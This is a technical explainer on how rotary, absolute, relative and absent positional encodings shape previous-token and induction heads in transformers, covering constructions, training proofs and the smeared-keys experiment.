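When the head multiplies a query by a key, the two rotations partly cancel:

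$$\text{score}(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \big(\rho(g_k)^i q_i^{(k)}\big)^\top \big(\rho(g_k)^j k_j^{(k)}\big) = \sum_{k=1}^{d/2} \big(q_i^{(k)}\big)^\top \rho(g_k)^{\,j-i}\, k_j^{(k)} .$$

In RoPE, position affects the attention score only through the distance between query and key. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) show in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* that for any query and any distance, some key gives the highest score at exactly that distance. The score therefore needn't fall as the distance grows, contrary to many accounts of RoPE.

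Their previous-token head follows from the same idea. Every key is the same vector $\psi$, and every query is $\psi$ turned back by one step, $\rho(g)^{-1}\psi$. For a single pair, the score becomes

$$\psi^\top \rho(g)^{\,j-i+1} \psi = \lVert\psi\rVert^2 \cos\big(g\,(i-j-1)\big).$$

At distance 1, the rotation of the key relative to the query exactly undoes the extra step, so the key and query line up. (The paper's figure turns the query back, while its proof turns the key forward, but the scores are the same.) A head without positional encoding can't pick out the previous token on its own, because two copies of the same token give it identical keys.

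With only the fastest pair, the score follows $\cos(\text{distance} - 1)$. It peaks at distance 1 but returns to 0.96 at distance 7, because 6 radians is nearly a full turn, and to 0.9998 at distance 45. The table compares this with the average of the four fastest pairs of a 64-dimensional head, which turn by 1, 0.75, 0.56 and 0.42 radians per token.

| Distance | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
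| Fastest pair | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.96 | 0.9998 |
| Average of four pairs | 0.76 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.19 | −0.26 | 0.72 |

Barbero and colleagues prove that even one pair can give the previous token as close to all of the attention as desired, for any fixed length of text. One radian is not a rational fraction of a full turn, so the cosine never returns to exactly 1 at another position, and a large enough $\psi$ can make any gap in score as large as needed. But the required $\psi$ is unrealistic. For the peak score to exceed the score at distance 45 by 5, it must be about 32,000. With the four pairs, a peak score of 21 gives the same margin over every other position up to that distance.

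The slower pairs remove the false peaks but make the true one less sharp, and the next-highest scores are now at its immediate neighbours. Further back, the four pairs will nearly line up again somewhere, so longer texts need more pairs. A previous-token head therefore needs fast pairs to separate neighbours and a mixture of speeds to avoid false peaks.

Trained models use the fast pairs for this purpose. Barbero and colleagues measured the size of each pair in the queries and keys of Gemma 7B, which has 16 heads per layer and 128 pairs per head. In most heads, the slow pairs were much larger than the fast ones. In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 stood out for using the fastest pairs. Head 5 attends to the current position and head 8 to the previous one.

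Head 8 doesn't follow the construction exactly. If its queries and keys lined up perfectly at distance 1, the score would equal the product of their lengths. On a short example with seven tokens after the start token, the actual scores were between 18% and 45% of that maximum, compared with 70% to 81% for most of the tokens in head 5. Barbero and colleagues expected a larger gap for head 8, because it has to learn a rotation as well. The previous token still scored much higher than the current token, between 13.7 and 35.3 compared with −1.5 to 5.2. The head can therefore attend to the previous token in the first layer, whereas GPT-2 small needs several layers to do this.

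Rotation is less helpful for the match. An induction head should recognise an earlier A equally well whether it was 10 or 5,000 tokens ago, so it needs pairs that hardly turn. Barbero and colleagues examined one slow pair in Gemma that turns by about 0.0002 radians per token. A query and a key that line up in this pair keep 98% of their score over 1,000 tokens. Over 8,000 tokens, the limit of Gemma's context, the pair makes about a quarter turn and the score falls to roughly zero. Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with one rotating pair can't keep its attention on a chosen token at every position in a long enough text. They suggest leaving the slowest pairs unrotated, which gave a slightly lower loss in models with 2 billion parameters.

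A single head can use rotary pairs for both position and content. For example, another head in Gemma attends to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. It uses fast pairs to detect the position and a slow pair to fall back on the start token. An induction circuit handles position and content in separate heads, which is consistent with the finding that strong induction heads are weakly coupled to the rotary encoding.

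### Heads with a fixed offset in larger models

The construction assumes that all tokens have the same query and the same key, even though a head computes both from the tokens. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, found something close to this in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They looked for heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back, which produces a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights.

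Their criterion was an average attention of at least 0.1 at one distance, over 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each. They left out the first four positions, which tend to attract attention regardless of content. All three models had heads that met the criterion at distances from 0 to 4. The threshold is more than 60 times what evenly spread attention would give on average, but a head can meet it while sending 90% of its attention elsewhere. Some of the heads at distance 1 may therefore be far less precise than the previous-token head in the textbook circuit.

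To test whether the heads depend on the text, Cheng and colleagues ran them on 500 sequences of random tokens. Most heads kept more than half of their average attention at the same distance, and many had as much as before or more. An induction circuit needs attention that doesn't depend on the text, because it must record the predecessor of any token, even when the two never occurred together in training.

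The queries and keys before rotation explain this. Separately for each, Cheng and colleagues stacked the vectors from all positions into a matrix and measured the share of its total squared size that lies along one direction. The share would be 1 if all the vectors were multiples of the same vector. In each model, these heads had an average share above 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both, while other heads had a lower share. The vectors also varied little in length.

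The residual vectors and the weight matrices don't have this structure on their own. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the token embeddings have a large component in common, so that they lie roughly on a cone, and the head's weights pick out that component. In Qwen, each head also adds a learned constant to its queries and keys, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that this constant outweighs the part that depends on the token. (One sentence in the paper has the sizes the other way round, which would undercut the conclusion.)

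If queries and keys are constant, the score is a sum of cosines in the distance alone:

$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{\ell=1}^{d/2} A_\ell \cos\big(\theta_\ell\,(i-j) + \varphi_\ell\big).$$

Here $\theta_\ell$ is the rotation speed of the $\ell$-th pair, while $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ come from the constant query and key. The head of Barbero and colleagues has $\varphi_\ell = -\theta_\ell$, so all the cosines peak at distance 1. With $\varphi_\ell = -5\theta_\ell$ they would all peak at distance 5, so RoPE also allows heads that attend to tokens at other fixed distances.

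The formula requires both the queries and the keys to be constant, but the measurements show only that at least one of them is. If the keys are constant but the queries vary, $A_\ell$ and $\varphi_\ell$ can change with the current token, and so can the preferred distance. The diagonal patterns show that this variation is limited in the selected heads, but the formula is still an approximation, and its accuracy probably differs from head to head.

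Cheng and colleagues also tested which speeds matter. They divided the pairs into fast, medium and slow groups and left about a tenth of all pairs unrotated, taking them from one group. Attention at the preferred distance fell most when the unrotated pairs were fast, somewhat less when they were medium and least when they were slow. This agrees with the calculation above, in which a head needs fast pairs to tell neighbours apart and slower ones to suppress false peaks.

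They found similar heads in Llama and Qwen at distances of 500 to 5,000, using a much lower threshold of 0.001. In Qwen, for instance, heads in the first three layers favour distances of 937, 804 and 1,934. An average weight of 0.001 is only about three times what evenly spread attention would give at these distances, so these heads carry little from any one position.

### A proof that training finds the head

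Cheng and colleagues also prove that gradient descent can produce a previous-token head with RoPE. Their model has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. The input is a sequence of pairs $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, followed by a final $x$ for the model to label. Each $x$ is one of $K$ perpendicular vectors, and the labels follow a linear rule that changes from sequence to sequence. If the final $x$ appeared earlier in the sequence, the model can return the label that followed it, so the task is a form of associative recall.

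The proof assumes much of the structure found in the trained models. All token vectors share a constant part, stored separately from the content, and the first layer computes its queries and keys from that part alone. Only the query matrices change during training. The first layer is trained while the second stays fixed, then the second is trained while the first stays fixed. The second layer's query matrix starts as the identity, so the layer attends slightly more to matching tokens even before it is trained.

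A further assumption concerns the speeds of the pairs. For the pairs that act on the shared part, the sum of cosines must have a single peak and be almost flat elsewhere:

$$\Big|\sum_{s} \cos(\theta_s x) - C_1\,\mathbb{1}[x=0] - C_2\Big| \;\le\; \frac{L\,C_1}{N} \qquad \text{for all whole numbers } |x| \le N ,$$

where $N$ is the length of the sequence, $\mathbb{1}[x=0]$ is 1 at zero and 0 elsewhere, and $L$, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The pairs that act on the content must turn very slowly, by at most the order of $1/N^2$ per token.

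Under these assumptions, the first layer comes to give the previous position at least $1 - \epsilon_1$ of its attention, where $\epsilon_1$ is of order $1/\sqrt{N}$. The number of steps this takes is at most of order

$$\frac{KN\log N}{\eta_1 C_1} + \frac{K \log(1/(K\epsilon_1))}{\epsilon_1 \eta_1 C_1},$$

with $\eta_1$ for the learning rate. In the second stage, the other layer learns to attend to the labels whose preceding $x$ matches the final one, and the loss becomes small. The two layers then form an induction circuit.

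For a fixed $L$ and a positive peak $C_1$, the assumption about the speeds conflicts with another of the theorem's assumptions once the text is long. The sums for all pairs of positions form an $N \times N$ table, and with $M$ cosines this table has rank at most $2M$. A table with a constant peak on the diagonal and a flat background has rank close to $N$. To approximate it within the stated tolerance, the shared part needs at least about $N - L^2$ dimensions, but the theorem also assumes that $N$ is much larger than the dimension of the whole vector.

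Cheng and colleagues plot the sum for the most active pairs in the three language models and find a clear peak, as the assumption requires. The plots support the general picture because a softmax needs only a peak higher than everything else, not a flat background. The theorem is better read as an idealised account of how the peak helps training than as a guarantee for models with 64 or 128 pairs and thousands of tokens. It also does little to explain why the layers would learn in this order, because the training procedure fixes the order in advance.

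### Induction by pointer arithmetic

In the circuit described so far, the positional encoding makes a previous-token head possible, and that head provides the keys for an induction head. The second circuit that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, which they call pointer arithmetic, copies positions and needs no previous-token head.

In the sequence X A B C A, the model should again predict B. At position 5, an early head looks for earlier copies of the current token and attends to the A at position 2. It copies the positional part of that vector, $p_2$, into the residual stream at position 5. A later head computes its query from this copy and moves it one step forward. With sinusoidal embeddings, the move is a rotation $R$ for which $R p_2 = p_3$, and the score for position $j$ is

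$$(R p_2)^\top p_j = \sum_\theta \cos\big(\theta\,(j-3)\big).$$

The highest score is at position 3, where the head finds B and copies it. The standard circuit stores a record at every position in advance, while this one looks up a position only when the token recurs.

The early head's task is complicated by the fact that the token at position 5 matches itself best. If the head splits its attention between both copies of A, it retrieves a mixture of $p_2$ and $p_5$, which the later head turns into $p_3$ and $p_6$. The mask hides position 6, so in principle the $p_6$ part does no harm. But if the embeddings change slowly, $p_6$ resembles $p_5$ and $p_4$, and some attention will leak to those positions.

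Several earlier copies cause a more serious problem. Suppose that A occurred at positions 100 and 300 and the head averages the two. After the step forward, one pair of coordinates contributes

$$\tfrac12\cos\big(\theta(j-101)\big) + \tfrac12\cos\big(\theta(j-301)\big) = \cos(100\,\theta)\cos\big(\theta(j-201)\big).$$

For $\theta = 0.01$, this is highest at position 201, halfway between the two correct answers. Only pairs that rotate faster can distinguish the two positions. The standard circuit avoids this problem because it compares each stored record with the current token separately.

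It is unclear how much GPT-2 relies on pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues mention the evidence briefly and don't report how often the circuit occurs or what it contributes. Experiments on GPT-2 small suggest that the model doesn't need the original positional vectors, at least for simple repetition. When these vectors were averaged in groups, the model still repeated "apple orange" and "orange apple" in the right order with over 99% confidence, although a pointer made from the averaged vectors could not have distinguished the two words. The circuit might instead use the positions that the early layers recompute. But the test with "ninja turtle pirate" shows that previous-token records matter in this model, so pointer arithmetic is at most one of two mechanisms.

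The circuit depends on copying a position, and a head can copy only what its values contain. With position-infused attention, the values come from $x_j$ without $p_j$. In the first layer, an A at position 2 therefore has the same value as an A at position 40, and the head's output contains no information about where the match was. This is why Olsson and colleagues conclude that their models can't use pointer arithmetic. The same holds for ALiBi, which changes only the scores, and for RoPE, which rotates the queries and keys but not the values. A model with any of these encodings could still recompute positions from the causal mask, as GPT-2 small does, and copy those. There appears to be no evidence so far that any model forms induction heads this way.

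## Induction without positional encoding, and encodings compared in training

A transformer can also work without an explicit positional encoding. Such a model, called NoPE, adds no positions to its embeddings and no distances to its attention scores, so it can learn about token order only from the causal mask. The mask carries this information, since GPT-2 small recomputes its fine-grained positions from it. Induction in a NoPE model depends on whether its layers can use that information to record the previous token, and whether they learn to do so in training.

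### One head without positions

A single NoPE head can't reliably attend to the previous token, because repeated tokens have identical keys. Barbero and colleagues prove this with a start token followed by the same token twice. If the query at position 3 gives both copies the score $a$ and the start token the score $s$, position 2 receives

$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{s} + 2e^{a}} < \frac12$$

of the attention, however large the weights are.

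This failure does little harm to induction, because positions 2 and 3 hold the same token and the head copies the right content from either. The sequences A B C and B A C show a more serious problem. At C, a first-layer NoPE head gives A the same score in both sequences, and likewise B, so its output is the same in both and doesn't indicate which token came just before C. In general, the output depends on the current token and on how often each token has occurred so far, but not on the order of the earlier tokens.

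Barbero and colleagues limit their result to a head in isolation. A head in a later layer receives vectors that earlier layers have changed, so two copies of the same token can have different keys.

### Recovering positions from the mask

*Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) constructs a three-layer transformer without positional encoding (NoPE) that does induction. The first layer recovers each token's position, the second contains a previous-token head, and the third contains the induction head.

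The first layer is based on a result by Kazemnejad and colleagues. Every text begins with a start token, and one coordinate of the embedding is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. A head that attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones averages this coordinate, which gives $1/t$ at position $t$. The MLP layer then converts $1/t$ to $t$ and stores it in the residual stream.

In the second layer, all queries are the same and the key at position $i$ is proportional to $i$, so the score at position $i$ is $C\,i$ for some constant $C$. The head therefore attends mainly to the latest unmasked position. This is the previous token, because Wang and Sato assume a strict mask, which hides the current position as well as the later ones. If $C$ is large, the previous token receives nearly all of the attention. The head copies that token's content as a separate record, and the third layer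 matches and copies as in the two-layer circuit of Bietti and colleagues.

For the sequence X A B C A, with a start token in front, the layers produce the following:

| Position | Token | Average after layer 1 | Position from the MLP | Record from layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2 | X | 1/2 | 2 | $r(\text{start})$ |
| 3 | A | 1/3 | 3 | $r(X)$ |
| 4 | B | 1/4 | 4 | $r(A)$ |
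| 5 | C | 1/5 | 5 | $r(B)$ |
| 6 | A | 1/6 | 6 | $r(C)$ |

At position 6, the induction head looks for $r(A)$, finds it at position 4 and copies B.

Ordinary transformers don't have the strict mask. Without it, the rising scores work like ALiBi with a slope of $C$, and the same 25% limit applies to attention on the previous token unless the head also suppresses attention to the current one.

The MLP layer also has to distinguish 1/500 from 1/501 at position 500, which is difficult because they differ by only about 0.000004. Barbero and colleagues consider it a practical limitation that the proof of this step relies on the universal approximation theorem, which guarantees that some large enough network can approximate the function.

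The construction uses three layers, one more than a model with a positional encoding needs. It shows that three layers are enough, but not that training will produce these weights or that two layers are too few.

### What two layers can do without positions

Two NoPE layers can perform a weak form of induction without a previous-token head. Suppose a first-layer head attends evenly to all tokens so far and writes the average of their records. The second layer then scores each position by the weight of $r(A)$ in that average, which at position $j$ is the number of As so far divided by $j$. In X A B C A, without a start token, this gives 0 at X, 1/2 at the first A, 1/3 at B, 1/4 at C and 2/5 at the last A. If the second layer also lowers its scores for positions that hold an A, B has the highest score.

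The method depends on the weight of A peaking right after A occurs and then shrinking. In this short sequence, B's score exceeds C's by 1/12, so multiplying the scores by 60 gives a margin of 5. With A at position 500, the same margin requires a factor of about 1.3 million. Repetition is also a problem. If A occurs at positions 100 and 300, its weight is 1/101 right after the first occurrence and 2/301 right after the second, so the head attends more to the first successor even if the second is just as relevant. A two-layer NoPE model might therefore do induction on short texts but fail on long ones.

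### Training with and without rotary encoding

NoPE models learn less well in practice. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained a RoPE and a NoPE transformer on 16 billion tokens of FineWeb, a collection of web text. The NoPE model's loss stayed visibly higher throughout training.

In a similar comparison, Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch on two datasets, with a context of 8,000 tokens, and varied which rotary pairs rotate. The table gives the models' perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

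| Pairs that rotate | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All (RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |

The gap between NoPE and RoPE is about 0.09 nats on the first dataset and 0.03 on the second. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the pairs closes 83% and 66% of the gap in perplexity, which fits the idea that heads use fast pairs to find neighbouring tokens. But the models without the fastest quarter also came close to full RoPE, although none of their pairs turns by more than 0.1 radians per token. Judging by perplexity alone, the fastest pairs help, but slower pairs can replace them.

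Gelberg and colleagues trace the gap to the start of training. To measure how strongly a head favours a positional pattern, they define

$$\mathbf{A}^c = \frac1T \sum_{i=1}^{T} \sum_{j \le i} c_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j\le i} c_{ij} = 0,$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$ and the numbers $c_{ij}$ describe the pattern. For a previous-token head, $c_{ij}$ is positive at $j = i-1$ and negative elsewhere. Attention that is spread evenly gives zero. The gradient of $\mathbf{A}^c$ with respect to the head's weights then limits how quickly the pattern can develop. In newly initialised models, this gradient was larger with RoPE than with NoPE in every layer, and the difference grew with depth.

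Their explanation begins with a text that repeats a single token. In a NoPE model, every position then has the same vector, so all scores are equal and the attention is even. Averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, and the MLP and normalisation layers treat every position alike, so the next layer also receives identical vectors. The gradients of the query and key weights are exactly zero. RoPE rotates the vectors by angles that depend on position, so the scores depend on distance even when all tokens are the same.

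Real texts contain different tokens, but their embeddings start close together because they are initialised with small random numbers. Gelberg and colleagues prove that if the initial vectors differ from their running average by at most a small $\epsilon$, a NoPE model keeps them close in all layers. With high probability, both $\mathbf{A}^c$ and its gradients are then at most a constant times $\epsilon$, whatever the length of the text. The constants may be large in practice, because normalisation enlarges small vectors along with the differences between them, so the measured gradients are stronger evidence than the theorem. But those gradients describe only the start of training, and a head can catch up once the embeddings have spread out.

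Gelberg and colleagues trained a RoPE model for 14,000 steps, removed the rotations and trained it for 2,000 more. Its final loss matched that of a model that kept RoPE for all 16,000 steps, and was lower than that of a NoPE model trained from scratch for the same number of steps. A network without positional encoding can evidently do nearly everything its RoPE counterpart does, so the main obstacle seems to be learning to do it. The loss doesn't show how the converted model finds the previous token, but it may recover positions from the mask, as GPT-2 small does.

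### Patterns that absolute encodings miss

Absolute encodings give a model positions from the start, but the model can still learn to use them unevenly. Wang and Sato study this in a two-layer model whose position vectors are random and unrelated to one another, so a previous-token head has to learn a separate link from each position to the one before it.

They build on an analysis by Bietti and colleagues, in which each of three weight matrices starts at zero and takes a single gradient step. The sequences contain a trigger token twice, and the model must predict the second time what followed the first time. The link from position $t$ to position $t-1$ then has a strength proportional to

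$$\frac1t \left[\left(1 - \frac1t\right) P(\text{first trigger at } t-1) + O\!\left(\frac1V\right)\right],$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The factor $1/t$ arises because the untrained head attends evenly, so the previous token supplies only one part in $t$ of what it copies. The probability matters because the link gets a useful signal only from sequences in which the trigger first appears at exactly that position. First appearances tend to come early. A token that makes up 2% of a random text is about 46 times as likely to appear for the first time at position 10 as at position 200.

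Wang and Sato use a relative encoding, which adds a vector $r_{-k}$ to the key of the token $k$ places back. The head learns to connect $r_{-1}$ with the current token. The strength of this connection is a sum over all positions where the trigger might have appeared, so it is the same at every position.

They tested this by training two-layer models on sequences of 256 characters with five triggers each. The model with relative positional encoding stored over 90% of the links it needed. The model with absolute positional encoding failed to store most of the links it needed for positions between 128 and 256, even though it had seen sequences of that length throughout training.

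The missing links matter when a trigger first appears late in the text. Its successor then has no usable record of the trigger, so the induction head has nothing to match. If the trigger had also appeared early, the head could use that earlier record. The model can therefore predict well on average and still miss a pattern because it first appears late.

This weakness depends on the choice of position vectors. Sinusoidal embeddings, and the helix in GPT-2 small, allow the same rotation to work at every position, so what a model learns at early positions can carry over to later ones. Wang and Sato point out a different weakness in their relative scheme. It ties the link to the current token, so a token that never occurred in training has no link, while the absolute model could still find its predecessor. A learned bias for distance 1 would avoid both problems, because it depends on neither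 the token nor the position.

### How many heads do the positional work

The encoding may also affect how many heads share this work. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with six layers and 16 heads per layer to report the distance between two trigger words, and deleted one head at a time. In the RoPE model, deleting one first-layer head lowered accuracy by about 60%, while deleting any other head made hardly any difference. An eight-layer model gave the same result. No head stood out with ALiBi or a learned relative bias. Results for absolute embeddings were mixed, with several important heads in the early layers.

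The comparison is of limited use because some of the models had not learned the task. RoPE reached 92.6% accuracy, but NoPE reached only 3.5%, and the learned relative bias also failed. Deleting a head from a model that performs that badly can't reveal much about where it handles position. The models that succeeded provide better evidence. Using RoPE in only one or two heads was enough for near-optimal accuracy, and latent attention reached 88.3% with no single indispensable head.

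Gu and colleagues also give a proof that RoPE favours a single head, but it doesn't establish a difference between encodings. They assume that RoPE receives a consistent learning signal, while for ALiBi they construct a batch of examples whose signals cancel. The first part of the argument doesn't use RoPE's rotations, so it would also apply to ALiBi under the same assumption.

Measuring the distance between two words is also a different task from copying the previous token. A language model with RoPE can spread the copying over many heads. In Pythia 1B, which uses RoPE, the experiment that removed induction ability deleted eight previous-token heads. Perhaps a small model with only one positional task doesn't need more than one head for it.

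### Texts longer than those in training

Unrelated absolute vectors offer no help beyond the training length, because the model has never learned links for the later positions. Wang and Sato trained both of their models on 128 characters and tested them on 256:

| Encoding | Accuracy, first 128 | Accuracy, all 256 | Previous-token score, first 128 | Previous-token score, all 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
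| Absolute | 82.8% | 79.3% | 0.546 | 0.198 |
| Relative | 87.3% | 89.7% | 0.951 | 0.934 |

The figures for all 256 positions include the first half. If both halves count equally, accuracy in the second half was about 76% for the absolute model and 92% for the relative one. Early occurrences of the triggers probably explain why the absolute model still did so well. (The score of 0.198 can't be a plain average over positions, because the first half alone would contribute 0.27.)

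Even a relative link that is equally strong at every position works on longer texts only if training has made it strong enough to outweigh the additional tokens competing for attention.

RoPE has no built-in limit on position, but distances longer than those in training produce angles that did not occur in training. The usual remedy is to slow the rotations. Position interpolation slows all pairs by the same factor, which would disrupt a previous-token head without further training. For a text twice as long as those in training, the score $\cos(g(\text{distance}-1))$ becomes $\cos(g(\text{distance}/2-1))$, which peaks two tokens back instead of one. YaRN, a more popular method, leaves the fastest pairs almost unchanged and slows mainly the others.

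Gelberg and colleagues found that heads with positional patterns kept their average attention under such scaling, while a head that matches content shifted its attention to other tokens. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head should therefore keep working, but content matching should get worse when the earlier occurrence is far away. Their retrieval tests are consistent with this. At up to twice the training length, a model with YaRN had steady perplexity but could not retrieve a fact placed far back in the text. It did about as well as a model given only text cropped to the training length.

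Removing RoPE after training and briefly retraining at the original length gave much better retrieval at twice that length. The converted model has no slow rotations to interfere with distant matches, but it still has to locate the previous token without RoPE. Good retrieval suggests that it can do this well enough, though the test doesn't isolate induction heads.

### What this suggests about timing

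Induction heads probably form later in NoPE models, which have lower gradients at initialisation and a higher loss, but neither measure shows when the heads form. The formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives indirect evidence about the other encodings. It has no term for the encoding, yet it predicted the emergence of induction heads in both GPT-2 models, which use learned absolute embeddings, and Pythia models, which use rotary encoding. This is evidence against a very large difference between the two encodings. The formula could still miss a moderate difference, because all the Pythia models used the same batch size and context length, so an effect of the encoding could appear in the fit as an effect of those settings.

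A direct test would be to train the same model on the same data with each encoding, using several seeds and saving enough checkpoints to track both the previous-token score and the prefix-matching score. The test should include NoPE models with two and three layers. If only the three-layer models formed induction heads on long texts, that would support the idea that recovering positions takes a separate layer. If both formed them late, slow learning of positional attention would be the better explanation.

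## Smeared keys: giving a one-layer model the previous token

In the circuits described so far, an induction head depends on an earlier round of attention. Olsson and colleagues removed that dependence with a small change to the attention layer, which they call smeared keys. They mix the preceding position's key directly into each key:

$$\tilde{k}_j^{\,h} = s_h\, k_j^h + (1 - s_h)\, k_{j-1}^h, \qquad s_h = \sigma(\alpha_h).$$

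$k_j^h$ is the key that head $h$ would ordinarily compute at position $j$. Each head learns one extra number, $\alpha_h$, which the logistic function $\sigma$ turns into a fraction $s_h$ between 0 and 1. The first key stays unchanged because it has no predecessor. The head works like an ordinary one when $s_h$ is near 1, but when $s_h$ is near 0, each later position has almost exactly the key of the token before it. Heads in the same layer can learn different mixtures, so some can do induction while others attend in the usual way.

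The values stay as they were, so a head that finds B through the key of A still copies B. (Later designs go further: *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling* (2024) mixes neighbouring values as well, and *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a module that mixes in the previous token's embedding.)

The mixture must use the original keys, although Olsson and colleagues use the same symbol for the old and the new key, which could suggest that each smeared key builds on the smeared key before it. In that case, the key of A would have weight $s$ at its own position and $s(1-s)$ at the next, so A would always outscore its successor and the model couldn't do induction.

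### A short example

Suppose that the keys of different tokens in the earlier sequence X A B C A are perpendicular. The query at the final A scores 10 with the key of A and 0 with every other key.

| Position | Token | Smeared key | Score | $s = 0.2$ | $s = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | $k(X)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | $s\,k(A) + (1-s)\,k(X)$ | $10s$ | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | B | $s\,k(B) + (1-s)\,k(A)$ | $10(1-s)$ | 8 | 5 |
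| 4 | C | $s\,k(C) + (1-s)\,k(B)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | $s\,k(A) + (1-s)\,k(C)$ | $10s$ | 2 | 5 |

At $s = 0.2$, B receives about 99% of the attention. At $s = 0.5$ it receives only a third, and the two As share nearly all the rest, so the head mostly copies the wrong token. A stronger match doesn't help there, because all three scores rise together. B's lead over each A is $10(1-2s)$, so B scores higher only when $s$ is below one half. Without smearing ($s = 1$), B would get about 0.002% of the attention.

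The best value for induction is $s = 0$, since the match doesn't depend on the attended token itself. Any larger value skews attention when a token appears twice in a row. In X A A C A, one A is followed by A and the next by C, so an induction head should give both successors equal attention. At $s = 0.2$, the second A scores 10, because both parts of its key match, while C scores 8. The head then gives A about seven times as much attention as C. The two-layer circuit avoids this because the current token and the record of its predecessor point in different directions.

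### Why the lower bound no longer applies

In the proof by Sanford and colleagues, Alice can add up the contributions of her own positions because each key depends on one token and its position. With smeared keys she can't, because the key at her bit $f_i$ also contains the key of Bob's token $e_i$. Leaving out the effect of position, the unnormalised attention weight at $f_i$ becomes

$$\exp\!\big(q \cdot \tilde{k}_{2i}\big) = \exp\!\big(s\, q \cdot k(f_i)\big)\, \exp\!\big((1-s)\, q \cdot k(e_i)\big),$$

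and Alice knows only the first factor. She could assume that every $e_i$ is 0 and send Bob the resulting sums. Bob would then have to correct the term at his index $i^*$, where $e_{i^*}$ is actually a question mark. To do that he needs $f_{i^*}$, which is the bit he is trying to find. Alice's short message is no longer enough, and the argument gives no lower bound on the size of the model.

A small smeared model can answer these sequences. In the earlier example, 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?, the correct output at the end is the 0 at position 4. With $s = 0.2$ and a match strength of 10, the attention scores from the final question mark are 8 for that position, 2 for each question mark and 0 for everything else. One head with three-dimensional keys is enough for the three symbols. The match strength needs to grow only logarithmically with sequence length, and a strength of about 22 puts roughly 98% of the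 attention on the correct position among a million.

When a sequence has several earlier matches, the head would also need a slight bias toward later positions, because the full task requires the most recent match.

### The experiment

Olsson and colleagues designed smeared keys to test whether induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning. They considered the absence of this jump in ordinary one-layer models weak evidence, since those models could differ from deeper ones in many ways. Smearing changes one specific thing and adds hardly any capacity. A layer with 12 heads gains 12 parameters, compared with its roughly 2.4 million attention weights.

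They reasoned that if induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should go through the phase change, and deeper models might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are one of several major mechanisms, some of the improvement in in-context learning should come early and the rest at the usual time.

The experiment compared smeared models with one and two layers to ordinary models of the same sizes, trained in exactly the same way. Of the one-layer models, only the smeared one went through the phase change. Both two-layer models went through it, but the smeared one did so earlier. At both sizes, induction heads and in-context learning changed together, as the first prediction required.

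The one-layer result is the more convincing of the two, because the model with smeared keys has a phase change and the ordinary model has none. The two-layer result is a difference in timing between single runs, which Olsson and colleagues plot without stating its size. They also write that in-context learning forms earlier for "two-layer and larger models", but their model details list smeared models with one and two layers only, so the experiment provides no evidence about timing in deeper models.

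A likely reason for the earlier start is that smearing removes a dependence between two heads. In the ordinary circuit, the matching head has little to match until a previous-token head forms, and the previous-token head contributes little to induction until another head uses its output. A smeared head has some access to the previous token as soon as $s$ is below 1. Even at $s = 0.5$, where the example fails, B gets a third of the attention, and training can then improve the match and the mixture.

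### What the intervention shows about cause

The one-layer result shows that an ordinary one-layer model doesn't go through the phase change because its keys lack information about the previous token. Once the keys have this information, one attention layer is enough. The result also counts against the idea that the phase change happens only when a model learns to compose attention layers in general, since the smeared model has just one.

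It is less clear that induction heads account for the whole improvement, because smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, which can be useful for more than induction. For example, a head could learn to attend to "York" more strongly when "New" comes before it, without matching the current token to anything. Induction heads are the most likely explanation because they form at the same time as the improvement, but the architectural change alone doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from them.

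Olsson and colleagues rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. They conclude that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large increase in in-context learning. Larger models may have additional mechanisms, and the mechanism may change during training.

Later work supports their caution, partly by showing what the in-context learning score measures. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, 2025) changed the training signal instead of the architecture. They trained a billion-parameter model and left out of the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair, which removed 31.7% of the tokens. After 5,000 steps, the model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random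 had almost no effect (93.5%).

The model developed fewer and weaker induction heads, and its in-context learning score never made the usual jump. Yet it could still learn tasks from examples when the answer was not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing the capitals of Greece and China. Over 34 such tasks, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples had the same answer as the question, it did better than the ordinary model, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Some copying remained, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do these tasks without any induction heads. But it does show that the in-context learning score, which smeared keys improved, mainly tracks copying.

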